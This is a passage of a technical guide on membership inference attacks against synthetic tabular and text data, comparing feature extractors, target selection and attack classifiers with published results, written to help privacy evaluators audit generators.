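| Share over 65, share who smoke, share with diabetes | ½, ½, ½ | ½, ½, ½ | ½, ½, ½ |
| Correlation between age and smoking | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Each of the other two correlations | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Records matching the target on age and smoking | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Records matching the target on all three | 1 | 2 | 2 |

Datasets A, B and C have identical histograms. Their correlations distinguish B from the other two but are the same for A and C, which differ only in how the three attributes combine. The counting queries give different results for all three datasets.

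Meeus and colleagues give two reasons why these counts help an attacker. If the generator preserves a count, that count will be larger by one, on average, when the target was in the training data. The target's influence is also likely to be local, so the generator produces extra synthetic records that share some of the target's values.

The number of possible queries doubles with each attribute. Meeus and colleagues used a 17-attribute version of UK Census, a public sample of the 2011 census, and sampled 100,000 of its 131,072 possible queries. Adult has 15 attributes and therefore only 32,768 possible queries, few enough to compute them all.

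A query works best when it covers enough attributes to distinguish the target from other people, but few enough that the generator preserves the combination. A query on one attribute counts everyone in the target's histogram cell, which includes many other people. A query on all 15 attributes may match only the target, but most generators do not preserve such detailed combinations, so the answer is nearly always zero. *Privacy Vulnerabilities in Marginals-based Synthetic Data* (Golob, Pentyala and colleagues, 2024) compared queries on one, two, three and five attributes of a demographic dataset, and three always gave the best results.

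Exact matches are rare in numerical columns such as income or age, so Meeus and colleagues count the records whose value is less than or equal to the target's. This works for unusually low values, but not for unusually high ones. For the 97-year-old, the query "age at most 97" matches every synthetic record, whether or not the target was in the training data. Adding "at least" queries would fix this with little extra computation.

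Houssiau and colleagues tested counting queries on MST, a differentially private generator that measures selected pairs of columns and reproduces their joint frequencies. They set ε to 10. The attacker knew 499 of the 500 training records and had to determine which of two people's records was the last one. They trained the attack with counting queries on 1,000 synthetic datasets and tested it on 2,500. It had an AUC of 0.70, compared with 0.63 for the earlier attack by Stadler and colleagues.

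With 2,500 test datasets, the sampling error of each AUC is about 0.01, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. Both attacks normally use a random forest, so the features are the most likely cause. However, the experiment covers one target in one dataset, so it gives little evidence of how large the gap would be for other people.

### Matching the features to the generator

An attacker who knows how the generator works can do better than sampling queries at random. MST learns about the training data only from the column pairs it measures, so its output can reveal information about the target only through those pairs. The histogram is sufficient for IndHist for the same reason.

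Golob and colleagues used this idea to build MAMA-MIA, a three-step attack on generators that preserve marginals. Marginals are the frequencies of values, or combinations of values, in selected columns.

1. **Find where the generator chooses its statistics.** The attacker modifies the generator's code to record which marginals it selects. For PrivBayes, these are conditional frequencies, such as the distribution of income given age and education.
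2. **Practise on reference data.** The attacker runs the modified code 50 times on samples of reference data and counts how often it selects each marginal. Each run can stop as soon as the selection is complete, before the generator produces any records.
3. **Score the target.** For each marginal F, the attacker divides the frequency of the target's values in the synthetic data by their frequency in the reference data. The score is the weighted sum of these ratios:

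ζ(t) = Σ w_F × P_synthetic(F(t)) / P_reference(F(t))

The weight w_F is the number of practice runs that selected F. Suppose 45 runs selected age with income, and 10 selected age with county. The target's age and income occur together in 0.6% of synthetic records and 0.4% of reference records, a ratio of 1.5. For age and county the ratio is 1. The score is 45 × 1.5 + 10 × 1 = 77.5. Dividing it by the total weight of 55 gives 1.41. A result above 1 means people like the target are more common in the synthetic data than in the reference data, which is evidence of membership.

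This attack misses any trace outside the marginals it predicts. Golob and colleagues point out that a data holder could weaken it by choosing MST's marginals by hand, because the attack's practice runs simulate only the default selection. The attack also doesn't transfer directly to a neural generator such as CTGAN, which has no list of marginals to record.

For the main comparison with counting queries, Golob and colleagues used 1,000 training records, ε = 10 and random targets. They gave the counting-query attack 4,000 shadow datasets.

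| Generator | AUC, counting queries | AUC, MAMA-MIA | Time, counting queries | Time, MAMA-MIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MST | 0.599 | 0.614 | 1.78 days | 14.0 minutes |
| PrivBayes | 0.565 | 0.578 | 6.44 hours | 11.2 seconds |
| Private-GSD | 0.498 | 0.612 | 8.85 days | 6.26 minutes |

The time saving is very large, but the evidence for better accuracy is mixed. Each AUC is an average over 30 trials with a standard deviation of about 0.1, so its standard error is about 0.02, which is larger than the differences for MST and PrivBayes. Private-GSD, which evolves a synthetic dataset until it matches the chosen marginals, is the clear exception, because counting queries did no better than guessing against it.

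The comparison also changes the classifier along with the features. The counting-query attack trains a random forest on examples, whereas MAMA-MIA uses a fixed formula and fits only the weights. MAMA-MIA's advantage may therefore come partly from needing fewer training examples. Golob and colleagues found that the counting-query attack became much weaker with only 50 shadow datasets.

MAMA-MIA also won the 2023 SNAKE competition, in which teams attacked synthetic data from several generators. On MST with ε = 10, it scored 0.79 and the runner-up scored 0.60, where guessing would score 0.5. The targets were households of at least five people who were either all in the training data or all absent. This is easier than identifying one person, so the score is not comparable with those in the table.

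### Features learned by a neural network

All the extractors so far require someone to decide in advance what to measure. Meeus and colleagues developed target attention, in which a neural network instead learns the features from labelled shadow datasets.

The method first removes duplicate synthetic records, noting how many copies there were, and ranks the rest by their distance from the target. It keeps the 100 closest. A small network converts each of these records, and the target itself, into a list of 20 numbers. The attention step then gives each record a weight aⱼ that depends on the target, with the weights adding up to 1, and combines the records into a single vector:

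h = Σ aⱼ vⱼ

Here vⱼ is another learned description of record j. A final small network turns h into a probability of membership. Training adjusts all these parts together, so the network can learn which neighbours matter and what information to extract from them.

Target attention could in principle detect patterns among nearby records that no counting query was written to measure. It cannot use a change elsewhere in the table, such as a shift in the overall variance, unless that change also affects the 100 closest records. It also has to learn to extract information that a counting query computes directly.

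Meeus and colleagues compared the two attacks on UK Census and Adult, with 4,000 shadow datasets for training and 200 for testing each target. They used two generators. Synthpop fills in one column at a time with decision trees, and BayNet uses a network of conditional probabilities. The table gives the average AUC over ten random targets and ten isolated ones, which are far from their nearest neighbours.

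| Data and generator | Random targets, counting queries | Random targets, target attention | Isolated targets, counting queries | Isolated targets, target attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK Census, Synthpop | 0.732 | 0.727 | 0.879 | 0.838 |
| UK Census, BayNet | 0.535 | 0.535 | 0.858 | 0.737 |
| Adult, Synthpop | 0.613 | 0.609 | 0.804 | 0.797 |
| Adult, BayNet | 0.618 | 0.594 | 0.810 | 0.763 |

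They also selected targets in two other ways, making 16 comparisons. Counting queries had the higher average in 14 and tied in one. Target attention had the higher average only on Adult with Synthpop, at 0.765 against 0.742, when the targets were the records with the lowest likelihood, calculated as if all attributes were independent. Several of the gaps are tiny compared with the variation between targets, including the one between 0.804 and 0.797 for isolated records on Adult.

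These results do not isolate the effect of learned features, because the counting queries went into a random forest of 100 trees while target attention has its own neural classifier. The network might have found equally good features but used them less well, or 4,000 examples might have been too few to train it. To separate these explanations, an evaluator could feed the learned vector h into a random forest, or the counting queries into a neural network.

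Counting queries remained more accurate than target attention when the attacker had no real reference data. In *Synthetic is all you need*, Guepin, Meeus and colleagues (2023) ran both attacks on isolated targets with the same datasets and generators. With real reference data, average accuracy was 77.1% for counting queries and 71.8% for target attention. When the attacker had only the published synthetic dataset and used it instead, the figures fell to 62.8% and 60.2%.

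Much of that fall occurs because the attacker's practice data are contaminated. If the target was in the original training data, the synthetic data that the attacker practises on already contain a trace of the target, even in the "without" examples. When Guepin and colleagues artificially removed this contamination, the accuracy of counting queries rose to 85.8%, higher than with real reference data. An evaluator who practises on synthetic data should therefore not attribute the whole loss to the feature extractor.

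### The target can matter more than the features

In the table comparing target attention with counting queries, the choice of targets affected AUC more than the choice of attack. For UK Census with BayNet, counting queries had an AUC of 0.535 on random targets, hardly better than guessing, and 0.858 on isolated ones, with the same features, classifier and generator. Across the four rows, moving from random to isolated targets raised the AUC of counting queries by at least 0.147, while the largest gap between the two attacks in any of the 16 comparisons was 0.121.

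Meeus and colleagues measure isolation by the average distance from a record to its five nearest neighbours. For two records, the distance is

d = 1 − (share of categorical attributes) × (cosine similarity of the categorical parts) − (share of numerical attributes) × (cosine similarity of the numerical parts)

Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are perpendicular. The method needs no shadow models, so an evaluator can rank a whole dataset before spending hours on each target.

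Stadler and colleagues chose people with one rare value, but this measure can also find people whose values are ordinary individually and unusual in combination. Isolated records stand out in a way that counting queries detect. On UK Census with BayNet, counting queries gave an average AUC of 0.858 for isolated targets, compared with 0.644 for targets with a rare value.

The choices of target and features also depend on each other. Ranking targets by distance may favour people with odd combinations of values over people with a single extreme value, for whom naive features might work better. Comparing results from evaluations that use different targets therefore cannot show which extractor is stronger, and all extractors may perform equally poorly if only random targets are tested.

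### Features for synthetic text

Evaluators must also choose features for synthetic text, which has no columns. A data holder can train a language model on private reviews or medical notes and publish text that the model generates. The evaluator then needs features that reveal whether a particular passage was in the training data.

*The Canary's Echo* (Meeus, Wutschitz and colleagues, 2025) compared three such features. The researchers added artificial test passages, called canaries, to datasets of film reviews (SST-2) and news articles (AG News), then trained the language model Mistral-7B on the data. The attacker saw only the synthetic text the model generated and had to determine which canaries were in the training data.

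One feature uses a bigram model, which predicts each word from the word before it. The attacker counts word pairs in the synthetic text and estimates

P(next word | previous word) = (count of the pair + 1) / (count of the previous word + V)

where V is the number of distinct words. Adding 1 prevents a pair that never occurs from having zero probability. Multiplying these probabilities along the canary gives its membership signal. Suppose V is 1,000, "chronic" appears 20 times and "fatigue" follows it 9 times. The estimate is 10/1,020, or about 0.0098. If "fatigue" followed only 4 times, it would be 0.0049, so the canary's score would halve.

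The other two features measure how similar the canary is to its 25 closest synthetic passages. Jaccard similarity is the number of distinct words two passages share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. Embedding similarity uses a neural network to turn each passage into a vector that reflects its meaning, then compares the vectors.

The same scoring rule divides each of the three signals by its average over four reference models. The experiment therefore isolates the effect of the features, unlike the comparison between counting queries and target attention. The table shows the results for canaries taken from the real datasets.

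| Feature | AUC, SST-2 | AUC, AG News | TPR at 1% FPR, SST-2 | TPR at 1% FPR, AG News |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bigram probability | 0.741 | 0.676 | 10.4% | 5.0% |
| Jaccard similarity | 0.602 | 0.590 | 2.9% | 3.2% |
| Embedding similarity | 0.586 | 0.565 | 2.0% | 1.6% |

The bigram model had the highest AUC for every type of canary in this comparison. More synthetic text improved it further but barely helped the similarity features. This seems to be because the generator rarely copies long stretches of a canary. In a later test on SST-2 with 50-word canaries, about 29.6 of a canary's word pairs appeared somewhere in the synthetic text when the canary was in the training data, and 28.0 when it was not. Eight-word sequences from the canary almost never appeared in either case. Training on a canary leaves many small changes in word frequencies, which a search for similar passages mostly misses.

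The length of the word sequences used as features affects the attack's AUC, as the size of counting queries does. For artificially generated canaries on SST-2, the AUC was 0.415 with single words, 0.616 with pairs, 0.581 with triples and 0.530 with sequences of four. Single words don't capture word order, and longer sequences occur too rarely to count reliably.

The test behind these figures favored the attacker, because the evaluators repeated each canary 12 times in the training data and gave the attacker the rest of the private dataset for training reference models. An ordinary passage that appears once would probably be harder to detect. An attacker who could query the trained model directly did much better on the same canaries, with AUCs of 0.911 on SST-2 and 0.993 on AG News, but part of that gap may come from information that never reached the synthetic text.

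The choice of target also affects measured leakage for text. Unpredictable passages are the easiest to detect in the model itself, but the model rarely produces anything like them when asked for a normal review. Meeus and colleagues therefore combined an ordinary opening with an unusual ending. On SST-2, the attack had an AUC of 0.760 on canaries that began with 30 ordinary words, compared with 0.673 on those with no ordinary opening and 0.741 on wholly ordinary ones. The benefit disappeared at a false positive rate of 1%, where the attack found 6.9% of the mixed canaries, 8.1% of those with no ordinary opening and 10.1% of the wholly ordinary ones.

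Later work still uses word-sequence features as a standard tool. *SynBench* (2025) uses them to test differentially private text generators, fitting a separate model to each of 100 synthetic datasets. *How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025), a practical guide, also describes the mixed canaries. *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing* (2026) describes bigram and similarity attacks and reports that strong membership inference is possible from synthetic text alone. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage* (2025) presents a related attack that also uses word sequences but requires querying the model.

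### Which extractors to run

An evaluator who has already trained shadow generators should run several extractors, because this usually adds little computation. In one experiment with Private-GSD, Golob and colleagues needed 387 days of processor time to generate 500 shadow datasets of 10,000 records. The rest of the counting-query attack took 19 minutes.

They also reduced the computation needed to test many people by using the same shadow datasets for every target. They put each target in a different random half of the datasets, so each dataset serves as a "with" example for some targets and a "without" example for others. The number of generators therefore doesn't grow with the number of targets, although the presence of the other targets adds some noise.

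| Extractor | Targets it is most likely to expose | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | Extreme numerical values, unique categories | Three features per column |
| Histogram | Rare values in a single column | Hundreds of features for a table like Adult |
| Correlations | Unusual pairs of values | Number of features grows with the square of the number of encoded columns |
| Counting queries | Unusual combinations of several values | A separate set of queries for each target |
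| Generator-matched statistics | People whose values affect the marginals the generator copies | Modifying the generator's code, then about 50 short runs |
| Target attention | People whose presence changes the closest synthetic records | Training a neural network for each target, with thousands of examples |

For a table with mostly categorical columns, a sensible starting point is to combine counting queries on three attributes with histograms and naive features. The last two take little compute and cover extreme values that "at most" queries miss. Correlations are worth adding when the encoded table has up to a few hundred columns. If the generator preserves known marginals, the matched attack should be among the first to try, and it may be the only one that is computationally feasible when the generator is slow.

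Target attention is a weaker first choice because it usually did worse than features based on counting queries and takes more work to train. It is most useful for checking whether the hand-designed features have missed something. For synthetic text, the evidence favours starting with word pairs and adding similarity features if time allows.

It is better to test each feature set separately as well as in combination, because a small set that works well alone can have little influence in a large ensemble. The evaluator must then choose the best-performing option on different shadow datasets from those used for the final result, since trying more extractors makes a high score by chance more likely.

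## Choosing the attack classifier

The evaluator needs a classifier to turn each feature vector into a membership guess. The usual candidates are logistic regression, random forests, gradient boosting, k-nearest neighbours and small neural networks. All of them can train on the same labelled shadow examples, but each represents some patterns more easily than others. The best choice depends on how the target changes the features and on how many shadow examples the attacker can produce.

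### Logistic regression

Logistic regression gives each feature a weight, adds up the weighted features and converts the total to a probability:

P(member) = 1 / (1 + e^−(b + w₁f₁ + … + wₚfₚ))

This works well when the target shifts many features slightly. Suppose an extractor produces 1,000 independent features, and the target's presence raises each one by a tenth of its standard deviation. A threshold on any single feature is right 52% of the time. But the sum of all 1,000 rises by about 3.2 times its own standard deviation, and a threshold on the sum is right 94% of the time.

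In practice, the attacker has to estimate the weights. A simple way is to set each weight to the feature's average among member examples minus its average among non-member examples. Logistic regression with a heavy penalty on large weights behaves similarly. In this made-up case, accuracy would depend on the number of independent training examples roughly as follows.

| Labelled examples | Accuracy on fresh outputs |
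|---|---|
| 20 | 63% |
| 100 | 76% |
| 1,000 | 91% |
| Unlimited | 94% |

When there are more features than examples, the classifier can usually fit any training labels perfectly, even random ones, and may still fail on fresh outputs. Regularisation limits this by adding a penalty for large weights. An L2 penalty, λΣw², spreads weight across related features. An L1 penalty, λΣ|w|, sets many weights to exactly zero, which helps when only a few features are informative. *A Zero Auxiliary Knowledge Membership Inference Attack on Aggregate Location Data* (2024) uses logistic regression with an L1 penalty, trains it on 400 examples and adjusts the decision threshold on another 100.

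Because of the penalty, a feature's units affect how much the classifier uses it. Suppose one feature is the mean hospital bill in dollars, which varies by thousands, and another is the share of patients with a rare disease, which varies by 0.001. The share needs a weight about a million times larger to have the same influence, so the penalty almost eliminates its influence. Evaluators can avoid this by standardising each feature: subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation, both calculated from the attack-training examples.

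Logistic regression also misses signals that exist only in combinations of features, as in the earlier example where membership depended on whether two features agreed. A weak result therefore provides little evidence about non-linear leakage. Adding products of features lets the classifier detect these signals, but 100 features have 4,950 pairwise products. *PSyGenTAB* (2026) reports an AUC of about 0.54 for a logistic-regression attack on synthetic clinical data and concludes that linear separability is low. That conclusion is reasonable, but an evaluator would need a different classifier to look for interactions.

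### Random forests and gradient boosting

A decision tree splits the training examples at a threshold on one feature, then splits each resulting group again. At each step the algorithm picks the split that best separates members from non-members. Stadler and colleagues measured this separation with Gini impurity, which is 2p(1 − p) for a group in which a share p are members. A group with equal numbers of members and non-members has an impurity of 0.5. Splitting it into two groups with 80% and 20% members lowers the impurity to 0.32.

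Scaling the features has no effect on a decision tree, because each split depends only on the order of the values. Trees can also represent interactions between features, since the second split can differ between the groups created by the first. A tree of depth one uses a single feature, so it cannot represent interactions. A very deep tree can isolate every training example, which amounts to memorising the labels.

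A random forest reduces this overfitting by averaging many trees. *Knock Knock, Who's There?* (2017), a study of membership inference on aggregate location data, explains that each tree trains on a sample drawn with replacement and that each split considers only a random subset of the features. This randomness usually makes the forest slightly more biased, but averaging the trees reduces its variance.

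The random subsets become a problem when useful features are rare. A common default is to consider the square root of the number of features at each split, which is about 70 for 4,950 correlations. Only one or two trees in a forest of 100 could then choose a particular correlation for their first split. Meeus and colleagues trained a forest of 100 trees, with a maximum depth of 10, on as many as 100,000 counting queries. That probably worked because many queries overlap, so a tree that can't choose one informative query can use another that covers nearly the same attributes.

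Forests are also inefficient when the signal is spread thinly across many features. In the example with 1,000 slightly shifted features, each split is barely better than chance, and a forest needs a great many splits to approximate the sum that logistic regression computes directly. If the whole shift were in one feature, a single split would reach 94% accuracy.

Gradient boosting builds its trees one after another. Each new tree h fits the errors of the current prediction F, and the algorithm adds a fraction η of the tree's output:

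Fₘ(f) = Fₘ₋₁(f) + η hₘ(f)

Boosting with small steps and shallow trees can combine weak evidence from many features and still represent interactions. But it usually keeps reducing the training error for as long as it runs, so with few shadow models it ends up fitting accidental differences among them. The usual remedy is to stop when the validation score stops improving. Boosting also chooses splits one at a time, as ordinary trees do, so when there are many irrelevant features it can miss two that are informative only together.

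### Nearest neighbours and small neural networks

K-nearest neighbours finds the k training vectors closest to a new vector and takes a majority vote of their labels. It is the most sensitive of these methods to scaling. If two synthetic datasets differ by $3,000 in mean bill and 7 years in maximum age, their squared distance is 9,000,049. Age contributes only 49 of that, so it has almost no effect on the vote. Standardising the features fixes this, but irrelevant columns still add to the distance because the method doesn't learn weights or splits that could exclude them.

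The votes also give coarse scores, with only six possible values when k = 5. If all five neighbors vote "member" for 3% of non-members, no threshold can identify any members at a false positive rate of 1%. Reporting TPR at low FPR therefore requires a larger k or a different classifier.

A small neural network passes the features through layers of weighted sums, each followed by a non-linear function. It can learn interactions that nobody specified in advance, but it has many more weights to estimate. With 4,950 correlations and 50 units in the first layer, that layer alone has 247,500 weights. Neural networks also need standardised inputs, and their results vary with the random starting weights, so evaluating a network requires more than one training run.

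*Membership Inference over Diffusion-models-based Synthetic Tabular Data* (2025) describes two attacks that use a generator's errors on each column of a record. One adds up the errors and compares the total with a threshold, so every column counts equally. The other gives the separate errors to a neural network, which can learn that some columns reveal more than others. Setting the threshold takes almost no training data, while the researchers set aside 20% of their labelled records to train the network.

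Choosing a neural network as the classifier includes deciding when to stop training it. Scassola and colleagues train a network to distinguish two synthetic datasets, then test whether it can tell which real records each dataset came from. They train it well past the usual stopping point, until its AUC on the synthetic records reaches 99%, because traces of individual people may appear only once the network starts to overfit. They warn that choosing the iteration with the best score on the real records would bias the result. They acknowledge that their privacy metric depends on the classifier's design and training.

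### Three classifiers on synthetic genomes

Oprisanu and colleagues compared combinations of three classifiers and four feature sets: naive, histogram, correlations and an ensemble of all three. Their three datasets covered 1,000 positions on chromosome 13 where people's DNA commonly differs. CEU has 117 Utah residents of Northern and Western European ancestry, CHB has 120 Han Chinese people from Beijing, and 1000 Genomes has 2,504 people from 26 populations.

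They attacked 10 random targets in each dataset and repeated the test 10 times with newly sampled training data. Each attack used five shadow models, with 100 synthetic datasets each. The test for each target and run used 50 synthetic datasets generated with the target in the training data and 50 without it. They also created an artificial outlier for 1000 Genomes, a person with only the less common DNA variant at every position, and tested it 10 times.

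The table shows the results for one generator, a restricted Boltzmann machine (RBM), a two-layer neural network that learns the distribution of its training data. Each entry is the percentage of results with a privacy gain below 0.25, which is the value for random guessing on Oprisanu and colleagues' scale from 0 to 0.5. Each result appears to be one combination of target and run, since 10 targets alone could not produce a figure such as 73%.

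| Data and targets | Classifier | Naive | Histogram | Correlations | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CEU, random | K-nearest neighbours | 10–15% | 10–15% | 10–15% | 10–15% |
| CEU, random | Logistic regression | At least 70% | 96% | 97% | 98% |
| CEU, random | Random forest | 62% | 73% | 73% | 69% |
| CHB, random | K-nearest neighbours | At most 11% | At most 11% | 0% | At most 11% |
| CHB, random | Logistic regression | At least 70% | 79% | At least 70% | 84% |
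| CHB, random | Random forest | 71% | 61% | At most 45% | 53% |
| 1000 Genomes, random | K-nearest neighbours | Under 6% | Under 6% | Under 6% | Under 6% |
| 1000 Genomes, random | Logistic regression | 50% | 45% | 43% | 43% |
| 1000 Genomes, random | Random forest | 44% | 25% | 8% | 50% |
| 1000 Genomes, outlier | K-nearest neighbours | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| 1000 Genomes, outlier | Logistic regression | 4 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
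| 1000 Genomes, outlier | Random forest | 3 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 8 of 10 |

For CEU, an evaluator who used only k-nearest neighbours would have concluded that most people were safe, because 84% to 88% of the results, depending on the features, were exactly 0.25. With logistic regression, almost everyone appeared to be at some risk.

However, these percentages count targets and do not measure the size of the leak. A gain of 0.24, which corresponds to an attack accuracy of 52%, counts the same as a gain of 0, which corresponds to 100%. If one classifier gave a gain of 0.24 for 98% of targets, and another gave 0 for 15% and 0.25 for the rest, the first would look much stronger in the table, although the second had the higher average accuracy and fully exposed some people. In the actual CEU results, k-nearest neighbours left 10% to 15% with no privacy gain. Oprisanu and colleagues do report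 that logistic regression gave the lowest gains overall for this generator on CEU and CHB, so its lead there is not only due to how targets are counted.

If a noisy classifier guessed at random, about half the results would fall below 0.25, so the logistic-regression figures for 1000 Genomes, from 43% to 50%, are no evidence of leakage. The outlier result of 8 out of 10 is also weak evidence. Random guessing would get at least 8 out of 10 right about 5% of the time. The table has eight such entries for logistic regression and the random forest, and if they were independent, the chance of at least one scoring that high by guessing would be 36%. Oprisanu and colleagues note that the attack's accuracy on the outlier was not much better than guessing.

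The k-nearest-neighbour results have a different explanation. The classifier probably could not distinguish the 100 test datasets and gave them all the same label. That would make it right exactly 50 times, for a gain of exactly 0.25, whereas independent coin flips would be right exactly 50 times in only 8% of tests. Nearly all the remaining gains were exactly 0 or exactly 0.5, which fits this pattern. Each group of 100 test datasets came from only two trained generators, one trained with the target and one without it. Giving one label to every dataset from the first generator and the opposite label to every dataset from the second would produce these gains.

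The classifier made less difference for some other generators. Recomb, a statistical model based on how DNA recombines between generations, leaked enough that even k-nearest neighbours put over 74% of CEU results below 0.25 with three of the feature sets, compared with 94% to 99% for logistic regression. For WGAN, a neural-network generator, logistic regression and the random forest both stayed close to the 0.5 expected from guessing. The choice of classifier seems to matter most when the signal is present but weak.

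### Why Stadler and colleagues found little difference

Stadler and colleagues tested the same three kinds of classifier on the Adult and Texas data and got similar results from all three. A random forest with 100 trees performed best across datasets, generators and feature sets, so they report only its results. On the genomes, logistic regression usually performed best and k-nearest neighbours much worse. No experiment has isolated the cause of this disagreement, but the two studies differ in several ways that could explain it.

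The most plausible explanation is that the best classifier depends on how the signal is spread across the features. Adding one person to a group of 117 slightly changes the frequencies at a large share of the 1,000 positions, and logistic regression can combine all those changes in a weighted sum. Many of the outliers that Stadler and colleagues chose had a rare category or an extreme value, which a tree can detect with one split. The 1000 Genomes results fit this account. That dataset is much larger, so each person changes the frequencies less, and logistic regression loses its lead even though the number of positions and the kind of generator are the same.

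The number of features could also contribute. The naive set has 45 features for Adult, 54 for Texas and 3,000 for the genomes. The correlation set for the genomes has at least 499,500, the number if each position takes up one column. That many columns would especially hurt k-nearest neighbours. A forest would also have more trouble finding a few useful features, whereas regularised logistic regression can combine many weak ones.

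Stadler and colleagues also used 10 shadow models instead of 5. With as few as 5, a classifier can easily learn to recognise individual shadow generators instead of the target's influence. Five more would probably help every classifier, but that alone seems unlikely to change their ranking.

Finally, the disagreement may be smaller than it looks. Two classifiers with average gains of 0.24 and 0.25 can fairly be called similar, even though 98% of the first one's results might fall below 0.25 and only half of the second's. To settle the question, researchers could run all three classifiers on both kinds of data with several hundred shadow models and report the AUC for each target. Houssiau and colleagues ran Stadler and colleagues' attack with logistic regression alongside the usual version, but they tested whether it could infer one person's missing attribute rather than membership.

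### Boosted trees on prediction errors

*MIA-EPT* compares two implementations of gradient boosting, XGBoost and CatBoost, on data from three diffusion generators. A diffusion generator learns to turn random noise into realistic records in many small steps. TabDDPM and TabSyn produce single tables, and ClavaDDPM produces several linked tables.

The attack measures how well the synthetic data predict each value in the target record. For every column of a synthetic table, the attacker trains a model to predict that column from the others. The attacker then hides one value of the target record at a time, predicts it, and records up to five features:

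- **Actual value:** the true value in the record.
- **Prediction:** the model's guess.
- **Error:** the absolute difference between the two, for numerical columns.
- **Error ratio:** the error divided by the size of the true value, for numerical columns.
- **Accuracy:** 1 if the model predicts the right category and 0 otherwise, for categorical columns.

For example, if a bank transaction is 500 and the model predicts 450, the error is 50 and the error ratio is 0.1. Some values are easier to predict than others, so how strongly an error indicates membership can depend on the actual value, even though that value isn't evidence of membership by itself. Boosted trees can represent this interaction without product features.

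The researchers had 30 trained instances of each generator from the MIDST competition, which tested membership inference on synthetic tables. They used 25 of each to train the attack and 5 to test it. The table lists the five best combinations for each generator, ranked by TPR at 10% FPR, a metric on which random guessing would score 0.100.

| Generator | Features | Classifier | TPR at 10% FPR | AUC |
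|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabDDPM | Actual, error, accuracy | CatBoost | **0.204** | 0.562 |
| TabDDPM | Actual, error | CatBoost | 0.192 | 0.551 |
| TabDDPM | All five | XGBoost | 0.190 | 0.550 |
| TabDDPM | Actual, error ratio, accuracy | CatBoost | 0.188 | 0.548 |
| TabDDPM | All five | CatBoost | 0.184 | **0.567** |
| TabSyn | Actual, error ratio, prediction | CatBoost | **0.150** | 0.538 |
| TabSyn | Actual, prediction | CatBoost | 0.146 | 0.530 |
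| TabSyn | Actual, prediction | XGBoost | 0.138 | 0.538 |
| TabSyn | All except error | CatBoost | 0.138 | 0.533 |
| TabSyn | Actual, error, prediction | XGBoost | 0.136 | **0.543** |
| ClavaDDPM | Actual, accuracy | CatBoost | **0.220** | **0.599** |
| ClavaDDPM | Actual, error ratio, accuracy | CatBoost | 0.200 | 0.574 |
| ClavaDDPM | Actual, accuracy, prediction | CatBoost | 0.198 | **0.599** |
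| ClavaDDPM | All except prediction | CatBoost | 0.198 | 0.574 |
| ClavaDDPM | Actual, error, accuracy | CatBoost | 0.194 | 0.590 |

The best features differ for each generator. For TabDDPM and TabSyn, the combination with the highest AUC ranks fifth by TPR at 10% FPR. The best classifier for TabSyn also depends on the metric, with CatBoost best by TPR and XGBoost best by AUC. An evaluator who chose the attack by AUC and then reported TPR would have understated the leakage that the other available attacks could detect.

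CatBoost appears in 12 of the 15 rows, but the table gives little reason to prefer it in general. Only two pairs of rows compare the classifiers on the same generator and features. With all five features on TabDDPM, XGBoost has the higher TPR and CatBoost the higher AUC. With actual values and predictions on TabSyn, CatBoost has the higher TPR and XGBoost the higher AUC.

Many of these differences could be due to chance. Every TPR in the table is a multiple of 0.002, which suggests the five test instances had 500 members in total. If so, a TPR of 0.20 has a standard error of about 0.018, nearly as large as the gap between first and fifth place for TabDDPM. Comparing attacks on the same records makes the differences somewhat more precise, but gaps of 0.002 or 0.004 still mean very little.

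Results from the wider competition suggest that the features and overall attack design can matter more than the choice between XGBoost and CatBoost. Shafieinejad, He and colleagues (2026), in *MIDST Challenge at SaTML 2025*, report that MIA-EPT achieved a TPR of 20% at 10% FPR on the hidden test data for linked tables, behind the winner's 23%. The winning team trained a neural network on the losses of diffusion models under different amounts of noise. *MIA-EPT* reports a TPR of 0.249 for that attack on TabDDPM, compared with 0.204 for its own best combination. By comparison, swapping XGBoost for CatBoost on the same features changed the TPR by at most 0.008.

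A classifier can also combine other attacks. In the competition's single-table track for attackers without access to the generator, the runner-up gave a final classifier the scores of two existing attacks, the record's numerical values and its distances to the synthetic data. Shafieinejad and colleagues report that this attack reached 22%, compared with 25% for the winner.

### Which classifiers to run

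A good minimum is regularised logistic regression and a random forest, because they detect different kinds of signal and train quickly once the shadow data exist. Gradient boosting is worth adding when there are at least a thousand labelled examples, especially if the meaning of one feature depends on another. K-nearest neighbours is better as an additional check, using a small, standardised feature set, than as the only attack. A neural network is most useful when it also learns the features or when there are many shadow examples.

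The next table gives starting points for attacks in which each shadow model supplies one synthetic dataset, which serves as one training example. The numbers are rules of thumb, partly based on the experiments below, and the right number depends on how strong the signal is.

| Classifier | Settings to tune | Shadow models per target |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | L1 or L2 penalty, penalty strength | 200–500 |
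| Random forest | Features per split, minimum group size, depth | 500–1,000 |
| Gradient boosting | Step size, tree depth, number of trees | 1,000 or more |
| K-nearest neighbours | k, scaling, number of features | 1,000 or more, with few features |
| Neural network | Layer size, penalty, stopping point | Several thousand |

The best evidence on how many shadow datasets an attack classifier needs is for random forests. Golob and colleagues found that increasing the training data from 500 to 4,000 shadow datasets improved the counting-query attack only slightly. Current evaluations often use more than 500. For example, Scassola and colleagues trained the generator 1,200 times for each attack that used counting queries and a random forest.

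Attacks that score one record at a time need fewer shadow models, because each model provides many labelled records. *MIA-EPT* used 25 shadow models for training, and *Breaking the Quality-Privacy Tradeoff in Tabular Data Generation via In-Context Learning* (2026) pools the records from 100 random splits. Thousands of records from one shadow model still share that model's peculiarities, so adding models is usually more useful than adding records from the same ones. Similarly, drawing 100 synthetic datasets from each of five shadow models still captures the peculiarities of only five models.

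To check whether there are enough shadow models, the evaluator can train the classifier on a quarter, half and all of them and compare the validation scores. If the score is still rising, more shadow models would probably improve the attack, and the measured leakage is likely too low. A flat score is less conclusive, because the classifier may be unable to represent the signal.

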